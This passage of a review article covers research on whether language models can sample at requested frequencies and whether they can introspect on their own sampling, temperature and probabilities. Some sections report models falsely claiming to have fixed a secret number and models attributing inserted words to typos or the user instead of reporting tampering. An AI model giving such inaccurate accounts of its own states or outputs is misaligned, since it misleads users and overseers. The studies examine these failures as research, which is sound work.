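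Suppose the prompt asks for a number from 1 to 12, all equally likely, and the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. Four of the twelve answers (1, 10, 11 and 12) begin with 1, so the first digit should be 1 with a probability of 4/12, and each digit from 2 to 9 should have a probability of 1/12. After a 1, ending the answer, adding a 0, adding a 1 and adding a 2 should each have a probability of 1/4. The number 12 then has a probability of 4/12 · 1/4 = 1/12.

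A model that gave the nine possible first digits equal probability would not sample evenly from 1 to 12. Each number from 2 to 9 would have a probability of 1/9, while 1, 10, 11 and 12 would each have 1/36, a total variation distance of 0.22 from the target. Sampling numbers evenly can therefore require uneven token probabilities.

In each training step, the software draws an answer, say 11, from the target distribution. It compares the model's probabilities with those in the tree at every point in the answer (before the first digit, after "1" and after "11"). The loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over these points.

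With hard targets, the software also draws an answer, but it trains the model to write that answer. If the draw is 11, a single example teaches the model to say 11. The researchers therefore train on each prompt 32 times with fresh draws, and the model should end up near the same distribution as with soft targets. This repetition avoids the problem of an ordinary dataset that contains a request for a random number only once, with 7 as the answer. Hard targets don't require a tree, but the researchers gave them about ten times as many training steps, 1,988 compared with 189. A typical run still took only 18 minutes on four GPUs, compared with 2 minutes for soft targets.

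### Results on 12 models

The researchers fine-tuned 12 models with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters and tested them on 12 families of distributions that the training had left out. For each test prompt they drew 1,000 numbers in independent calls. They measured how far, on average, the numbers would have to move to match the target, and divided this by the width of the middle 90% of the target distribution. An ordinary random number generator would score about 0.01 on a bell curve. This table shows the error for five of the models:

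| Model | Before training | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.332 | 0.154 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.370 | 0.244 | 0.183 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

Training typically cut the errors to between a quarter and a half of their earlier size, still far above those of a real random number generator. A few absurd answers inflate some of the scores from before training. For example, GPT-OSS-20B once answered with about 10³¹ when asked to sample from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and such answers roughly doubled its score in the table.

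Some of the test families, such as a bell curve with its ends cut off, resemble the training families. Others are quite different, including one with four separate peaks at positions given in the prompt. No training family has more than one peak inside its range. The improvement also held when the prompt was reworded. Across three other versions of the prompt, each fine-tuned model's token probabilities had smaller errors with its worst version than with the best version before training. Fine-tuning also worked better than asking for a seed string, a method that few of these models could follow reliably.

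Models trained on soft and hard targets were about equally accurate. When the researchers extended soft-target training to 2,016 steps for four models, they couldn't distinguish the results on these tests from those of hard-target training. The short soft-target runs had already reached similar token probabilities, but nobody tried hard targets with equally few steps.

The choice of training distributions seems to matter more. The researchers repeated the training of Zhang and colleagues, whose published targets all give every option equal probability, on four models. On the new distributions, the errors in token probabilities were 2.7 to 5.7 times as large as after soft-target training, even though the training took seven times as many steps. On open lists such as fruits and names, where neither method had trained on the task being tested, each method gave the more even answers on two of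 the four models. Training on equal probabilities apparently teaches a model to vary its answers, but is much less effective at teaching it to match a requested distribution.

### Choices without a list of answers

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* tested 102 requests that state no probabilities and list no options, such as a request for a random city, with 100 independent calls for each. None of them resembled the numerical training prompts. The share of distinct answers rose for 8 of the 12 models with both training methods, soft targets and hard targets. For Qwen3-14B, it rose from 11% to 49% with soft targets and 36% with hard targets. Gemma 3 27B named one of its four most common cities in 74% of calls before training, compared with 15% after training with soft targets and 24% with hard targets. But both Llama models became less varied, and the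 larger one's share of distinct answers fell from 36% to about 18%.

More varied answers can still have the wrong frequencies. Cities have no obvious target frequencies, but each day of the week should come up about 14% of the time. Qwen3-14B answered Wednesday in 80% of calls before training, and its most common answer still made up about 40% afterwards.

Longer training also reduced some of the new variety. Before training, two tokens typically covered 90% of the probability for the start of Qwen3-14B's answer. That number rose to 211 after the short soft-target run but was only 54 after the long run, even though the model's sampling from numerical distributions got no worse overall. Some of the variety may therefore have been a side effect of brief training rather than a sign of a general skill at random choice.

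The researchers also repeated the test with medical quiz questions, whose correct answers should be spread evenly across positions A to D. For Qwen3-14B, the total variation distance from an even spread fell from 0.28 to about 0.19. For GPT-OSS-20B with soft targets, it fell from 0.17 to 0.06, but the share of questions in the required format also fell, from 100% to 21%.

### Losses in other skills

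The training hurt arithmetic most. On a small set of school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B solved 62% before training, but only 2% after training with soft targets and 3% with hard targets. Qwen3-14B solved 86% before training, 90% after training with soft targets and 88% with hard targets. The researchers suspect that thousands of examples with a bare number as the answer made some models less likely to write out their reasoning. Average scores for general knowledge and common sense rose slightly, and most of the models predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, so the training had not simply flattened all their probabilities.

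These losses are hard to justify for a coin with stated odds, because a line of code can sample at exactly those odds. The paper makes the same point and recommends fine-tuning mainly for requests like the random city, where using code would require someone to list all the options first.

### Rewarding a group of answers

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to match frequencies, but the reward for an answer has to depend on how often the model gives that answer, so it must be computed from a group of samples. If the target is 70% heads, neither "heads" nor "tails" is a wrong answer, and giving each a fixed reward never makes a 70/30 split the best strategy.

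*Sample What You Say*, by Arabi and colleagues, builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that draws a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If the whole group receives a single score for how well it matches the target frequencies, every answer's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

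The researchers tried to make this idea work by drawing 256 answers, splitting them into four groups of 64 and comparing the groups' scores. On most of the training distributions, the typical error didn't fall. The signal was weak because the answers within a group still shared one reward. If a group contained too many heads, its heads and tails got the same reward or penalty.

The version that worked gives each answer its own reward, which they call the witness advantage:

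Aᵢ = 2 · (target probability of answer i − its share among the other answers in the group)

Suppose the target is 70% heads and a group of 11 answers contains ten heads and one tails. For each heads answer, nine of the other ten answers are also heads, so the reward is 2 · (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4. For the tails answer, none of the others is tails, so the reward is 2 · (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. GRPO then subtracts the average of about −0.31, which gives each heads answer −0.09 and the tails answer 0.91, so training makes tails more likely. Once the model gives heads 70% of the time, the rewards average zero. Arabi and colleagues prove that without the subtraction, this reward moves the model, on average, in the direction that most quickly reduces the sum of squared differences between its probabilities and the targets. With groups of 64, the subtraction shifts the best solution by a total variation distance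 of at most 0.016.

The size of the reward matters for rare answers. A simpler reward that depended only on whether an answer was too common or too rare worked about as well for most distributions, but failed for those with many unlikely outcomes. For these, the typical distance from the target stayed at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. In a group of 64 answers, an outcome with a target of 0.1% looks too rare if none of the other 63 match it, and too common if even one does, since one match is already 1/63 of them. The simpler reward therefore keeps pushing the outcome's probability up until it reaches about 1.1%.

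The prompt gives the target distribution, and the model doesn't have to state it before sampling. The researchers trained one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for one to three hours on one GPU. For a coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time, training reduced the probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, still about eight times the target. They measured the other results in excess distance, which corrects for sampling noise. Excluding distributions with many rare outcomes, training removed 79% of the excess distance on the training targets and 67% on new parameters for the same families of distributions. On five new families, where the prompt listed the possible outcomes, it removed 36%.

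Supervised training with the loss from Zhang and colleagues matched the training targets more closely than training with the witness advantage. It also did better on new parameters, but slightly worse on new families. However, it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.4% to 48.2%, and its score on a test of following instructions from 51.2% to 28.1%. Both scores stayed about the same with the witness advantage.

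The method also worked for simulated opinion surveys and draws from an urn. The prompts gave the share of people in a country who chose each answer to a question, or the colors of the balls in the urn, and asked for one draw. Training removed 80% to 92% of the excess on new prompts of these kinds. When the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them from the country or the contents of the urn, training still removed 56% to 69%. On a task with stated book preferences, which the training had not included, it removed 61% to 72%. This time the MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

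This approach depends on the model's answers varying. If all 64 answers in a group are heads, each receives the same reward and the subtraction again leaves zero. With GPT-4o's logit gap of 14.75 on the 70/30 task, a model would produce the rarer answer about once in 2.5 million draws, but a run of 600 steps with 256 answers each draws only about 154,000. The model would probably never produce the rarer answer in training, so it would have to learn from other prompts where its answers varied more. Supervised training on soft targets doesn't depend on which answers the model writes, so it would correct the gap directly.

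### Several answers in one response

Training can also teach a model to give several answers at once. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write a set of different answers to a question, with a confidence for each. In one example, for a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, the model listed tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30.

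For a set of K answers, the reward is

R = (number of correct answers) − (1/K) · Σᵢ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

where qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term penalizes confidences that don't match how often the answers are right. In a version of the training without confidences, the average number of correct diagnoses per set rose to 0.79, compared with 0.62 for three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer. The sets also took 43% fewer tokens. However, the first diagnosis in the set was right 42% of the time, while a single answer from the other model was right 50% of the time.

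This method trains a model to state a distribution. A model that drew a diagnosis at random with these probabilities would answer tuberculosis in 40% of calls, but a model that maximizes the reward can list tuberculosis in every call and needs no randomness. Puri and colleagues can therefore score each response by itself. The confidences describe how likely each diagnosis is to be correct, which may differ from how often the model would give it as a single answer.

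### Other temperatures

All three studies of random draws tested their fine-tuned models at temperature 1, so we don't know how accurate the trained frequencies are at other temperatures. They would probably shift, since the softmax formula turns a perfect 70/30 split at temperature 1 into about 84/16 at 0.5.

Changing the temperature can distort even a uniform distribution if some answers take several tokens. For example, a model that writes one digit per token might learn to pick each number from 1 to 12 with equal probability at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability that the first digit is 1 rises from 1/3 to 2/3, so 1, 10, 11 and 12 each come up 16.7% of the time, and the numbers from 2 to 9 only 4.2% each. At a temperature of 2 the bias reverses, with 5% for each of those four numbers and 10% for each of the others. A model whose tokenizer treats every number up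 to 12 as a single token would keep the distribution uniform at all these temperatures.

Changing the temperature can't replace the training. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* tested the models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 before fine-tuning them. Higher temperatures reduced the error somewhat for the larger models, but at a temperature of 3, every model gave a valid number in at most 30% of calls.

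Developers who know which temperature they will use could train for it. The soft-target loss divides the logits by a temperature, which the researchers set to 1, before comparing them with the tree. If it were set to 0.5, the model would learn smaller gaps between the logits to suit that setting, and its frequencies would be wrong at temperature 1.

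## What do success and failure show about a model's access to its own sampling?

A model that answers A in 70% of calls and B in 30% has the right gap between two logits, and it can have that gap without any information about the sampler. The base version of Mistral 7B came within 0.03 of a 70/30 target, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. Arabi and colleagues moved a small model's frequencies much closer to the targets by rewarding its answers, and their method didn't require the model to represent random numbers, temperatures or reruns.

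Failure is just as ambiguous, because a model can have information about its sampling and still fail to randomize. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o in the prompt how often it had given each answer in 200 earlier runs, its next-token distribution stayed peaked and its draws barely improved. Answer frequencies are evidence that a model has access to its own sampling only if a model without access would probably have produced different frequencies, and few of the tests so far meet that condition.

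### A setting the network doesn't receive

Changing the temperature could provide a better test. With two options, the temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T:

odds at T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Logits that give a 70/30 split at temperature 1 give about 84/16 at temperature 0.5 and about 60/40 at temperature 2. To produce 70/30 at every temperature T, the network would have to set the gap between the two logits to T · ln(7/3), which is 0.42 at T = 0.5, 0.85 at T = 1 and 1.69 at T = 2.

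The model can't do this with a one-word answer unless the prompt mentions the temperature. The network receives the same text at all three settings and computes the same logits, so at most one of the three splits can be right. A more capable model would have the same problem. The exception is a fair coin, because equal logits give an even split at any temperature. Fair-coin tests therefore can't show whether a model has information about its temperature.

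Researchers can also misjudge how often a model gives each answer if they look only at token probabilities. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), the probabilities that modern software returns can differ from those the sampler uses, because the returned values don't account for temperature. A model that appears to have a 70/30 split may therefore answer A in 84% of calls.

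A seed string avoids much of this problem. In the earlier example, each character independently has a 70% chance of an even code, and an even sum means heads. Suppose the 70% comes from a choice between two characters at temperature 1. This table shows the percentage chance of an even sum at other temperatures, with 10 characters and with 45, about the average length of DeepSeek-R1's strings. For comparison, the second column shows the percentage chance of answering A in a one-word answer whose logits give A 70% at temperature 1.

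| Temperature | One-word answer, target 70 | Sum of 10 characters, target 50 | Sum of 45 characters, target 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 51 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 87 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The network needs no information about the temperature for this method, because a long string still contains enough randomness at moderately low temperatures. The method fails near zero because the model writes almost the same string every time. High temperatures make the string more random but also disrupt the calculation. If the correct token leads its only rival by a logit gap of 14 at each step, at least one error in 300 tokens is very unlikely at temperature 1 but has a probability of about 24% at temperature 2.

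Success with a seed string is weak evidence of access too, because the researchers supplied the method. A model that came up with the method unprompted would show some knowledge that its output is sampled, but it could have learned this from text about language models.

### Inferring the temperature from text

Once the sampler has drawn some tokens, the text contains indirect information about the temperature. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tracked the entropy of models' next-token distributions as the models wrote long texts. The entropy stayed roughly constant at temperature 1, fell at low temperatures and rose at high ones, even in a base model. Text drawn at a low temperature contains few surprising tokens, which makes the network's later predictions more confident. The temperature therefore affects the network's computation, but only through the text.

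Comșa and Shanahan argue that a model can introspect in a minimal sense by using such clues. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. They asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and answered "HIGH". The temperature had influenced the report through the sentence.

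By contrast, Comșa and Shanahan don't count Gemini's account of writing a poem as introspection. The account included a claim to have read the poem aloud several times, which suggests that Gemini was imitating human writers. The temperature reports were only examples, and they didn't measure how often such reports are correct.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows them the thermometer, the person can correctly report a fever without introspection. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence doesn't meet this standard if another model could read the same sentence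 and judge equally well.

They repeated the elephant test with four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence. Whatever the real temperature, all four models nearly always reported a high one after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. The reports evidently followed the style of the text, and the prompt could change that style more easily than the temperature could.

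In a second test, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did. Accuracy was no better than chance in either case, and if neither can infer the temperature from a sentence, the test can't show which has better access to it. Longer texts might contain clearer clues, but an outsider could use those too.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines strict privileged access in a similar way. The model must be able to access a quantity because its internal states encode it, and an outsider with only the input and output text must be unable to recover that quantity reliably. The paper mentions the sampling process as an example of an internal state, but the sampler is normally outside the network. The network gets information about the temperature only from the text, so its knowledge of the temperature can't be privileged in this sense.

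### Thinking of a number

The network also cannot access the result of a future draw. This matters in guessing games, where a model may claim to have picked a secret number. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 models could silently settle on a number from 1 to 10, as a person can. They asked the model to think of a number without revealing it, followed by a standard reply confirming that it had. They then asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on up to 10, with 200 fresh runs for each number.

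If a model has settled on a number x and answers honestly, it says yes only when the question names x. The share of yes answers for a number i therefore equals the probability that x is i, and these shares must add up to 1:

Σᵢ P(yes to i) = Σᵢ P(x = i) = 1

This table shows the sums at temperature 1:

| Model | Sum of the "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
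| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.045 |
| o4-mini | 0.030 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.005 |
| o1-mini | −0.005 |
| GPT-4o (May and November 2024), GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |

The figure for o1-mini must be a misprint, since a sum of frequencies can't be negative. Most of the models denied almost every number. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating how likely a guess is to be right. With ten possible numbers, each guess has only a 10% chance, so "no" is always more likely to be correct. Yang and Zhang found a similar cutoff, with models almost never giving an option whose stated probability was below 50%. A sum near 0 shows that a model isn't honestly reporting a fixed number, but the immediate cause may be that it can't give an unlikely answer at the right rate.

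A sum near 1 doesn't prove that a number was fixed, either. With ten numbers, a model that had no number in mind but said yes to each question 10% of the time would score exactly 1. The August version of GPT-4o came close to 1 for ten numbers, but its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. When the range was 1 to 2, the sum was 0 because the model said no to both numbers in every run.

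The same data allow a stricter test of whether the model had stored a number. The text before the question was identical in every run, so the network's state was too, apart from rounding differences. Any number stored in that state would have been the same in every run, and accurate answers would have been yes to that number every time and no to the others. GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of runs, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. At a temperature of 0.1, it answered yes to 7 in 89.5% and to 6 in 8.5%, which is closer to the pattern expected from a stored number. But a model that favors 7 whenever it is asked would produce the same pattern without having stored anything.

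Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this more directly with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over all ten options. But when the text stated which option was the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. He also let the sampler pick an option and added it to the conversation, and they kept to it in about 99% of continuations.

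A network could still choose a number without writing it down. Later steps can use parts of its earlier computation, so it could in principle derive a number from the prompt and store it for later. But it would choose the same number in every run with the same text. If the model wrote its own confirmation, the number could depend on the wording, say 3 after "Got it" and 8 after "Okay", so the confirmation would act as a very short seed string. Both experiments rule this out by using the same confirmation each time.

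*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that a model's preference among a set of answers can become stable before any of them appears in the text. This is compatible with Shkolnikov's argument, because the preference depends on text the sampler has already drawn.

### Twenty questions

In *Demystifying the oracle*, Tufino (2026) describes a classroom version of 20 Questions that shows the role of the sampler. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers yes-or-no questions about an object that nobody has specified. Students can return to an earlier question and rerun it with the same history.

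In one game, the model had said that the object was man-made. When the player asked whether it was relatively small, the model answered yes 14 times and no twice in 16 attempts. The game that continued from a yes ended with a lamp, and the one that continued from a no ended with a car, so one sampled word had apparently changed the object.

The demonstration doesn't prove that the model had no object in mind, because "relatively small" is vague and someone thinking of a lamp might answer either way. Asking the model to name the object at the same point in each run would be a better test.

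Contradictions in a longer game are also weak evidence. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing its secret object with others, and it avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. When they told it the object at every step, it still did so in only 21%. Most of the contradictions must therefore have had another cause, such as mistakes about which objects are heavier or harder.

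A model's false report about a secret number doesn't show that it has no internal states worth reporting, because people also give false reports about themselves. They can forget a secret number or switch to another one, and in 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often misreport the causes of their behavior. But the argument from identical text doesn't depend on whether self-reports are accurate. Variation inside a person's brain could lead them to silently pick 3 on one occasion and 8 on another, while a standard network has no comparable source of variation until the sampler draws a token.

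Models that reason before answering can get around this by writing the number in their reasoning, if the software keeps that text for later turns. The choice is then hidden from the user but available to the network.

### Do models have privileged access to their own probabilities?

The network itself produces the token probabilities, but not the temperature or the random number. A model could therefore have better information about the probabilities than an outsider does. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) report evidence in *Looking Inward* that trained models have such an advantage.

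In "Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024), researchers trained models to answer hypothetical questions about their own behavior, such as what the second letter of their answer to a certain prompt would be. They also trained other models to predict the same behavior from the same number of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the results.

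One of their tests compares the frequencies a model predicts for its sampled answers with the actual ones. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%. The second letter is then "a" in 70% of runs. The training used only each model's answers at temperature 0, which contain no information about such frequencies. Yet on a new task about animals, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies at temperature 1 fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training another model to predict Llama reduced the gap only to 21.3 points.

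Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its answer and then works out the letter. This would also explain why the trained models failed to predict properties of longer texts, such as the length of a response, since a network probably can't simulate a long text in one step.

The result doesn't show that the model can state its frequencies. The researchers estimated the predicted distribution by asking the hypothetical question 20 times at temperature 1 and counting the answers. A model could do well by answering "a" in 70% of runs, even if it would never write "70%" when asked for the figure. The model doesn't need to know the temperature either, because the sampler draws both the animal and the prediction.

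Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 open models that hadn't had this training. In one experiment, they computed which of two words each model considered more likely after a given text, then asked it which word was the better continuation. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model. They didn't, even when the other model differed only in the random numbers used to start its training.

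They suggest that the earlier study might have found an advantage because it trained models to predict themselves and didn't control for how similar the models were. Their own test is also limited, because which word is better is a question about language, and a model could answer it sensibly without trying to report its own probabilities. Together, the studies suggest that training can give a model a limited ability to predict its own short answers, but they give no reason to expect this ability in an ordinary chatbot.

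Other experiments test whether models can tell that a word in their reply was unexpected. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted an unlikely word into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually said the word was an accident, but it was more likely to call it intentional if the researchers had first added a representation of the word to its internal activity. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended partly on the model's internal state.

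Models often leave such information out of their answers. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaced words while 19 models were writing. The swap lowered the probabilities that every model assigned to the text that followed, but almost none reported any tampering. When a model mentioned the odd word, it attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether 14 models could distinguish the original assistant replies in existing conversations from replacements taken from another source. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every model saw the same conversations, so the test didn't measure whether a model recognizes its own words. Another reader could also notice a change of style. Even a model that always recognized an unlikely word wouldn't necessarily know how often it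 would have written each alternative.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A model can forecast its own answers from general knowledge, from its earlier answers or from direct access to its own probabilities. In a good experiment, each of these sources would lead to a different forecast.

Researchers could take an open model and train several copies to choose between two invented words, "blick" and "dax", each at a different rate. One copy might choose "blick" 70% of the time and another 20%. General knowledge would not help a copy predict its own rate, because nothing about the words suggests which one it chooses more often. This is an advantage over tests of ordinary behavior, where models often resemble one another. Blandfort and Pawar found that the average behavior of other models predicted a model's behavior much better (a correlation of +0.53) than its own forecasts did.

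The researchers would then ask each copy to write down how often it would choose "blick" in 100 independent calls. This table shows the forecasts that each source of information would produce for the 70% copy, as percentages:

| Condition | General knowledge | Reading earlier answers | Direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier answers visible | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Answers from the 20% copy shown as its own | 50 | 20 | 70 |
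| Internal change lowers its rate to 40%, no answers visible | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Temperature of 0.5 raises its rate to 84%, no answers visible | 50 | 50 | 70 |

The original model and the other copies should make forecasts for the 70% copy too. If they do equally well without seeing its answers, the 70% copy has no privileged access.

The internal change in the third row helps rule out the possibility that a copy might have learned during training that "blick" is common without having access to its current probabilities. Researchers could change those probabilities during the test by altering the network's internal activity, much as they did in the experiment with unexpected words. They would also need to ask for a forecast for "dax", in case the change led the model to write larger or smaller numbers in general. Binder and colleagues did something similar when they trained GPT-4o to imitate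 another model's answers. Without further training in self-prediction, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. But they changed the behavior through training, not during the test.

In the last row, even perfect access to the network's probabilities leads to the wrong forecast, because the temperature is applied after the network has finished. If the forecast changed with the temperature when no sampled text was visible, the researchers should look for a mistake in their setup, such as instructions that mention the temperature.
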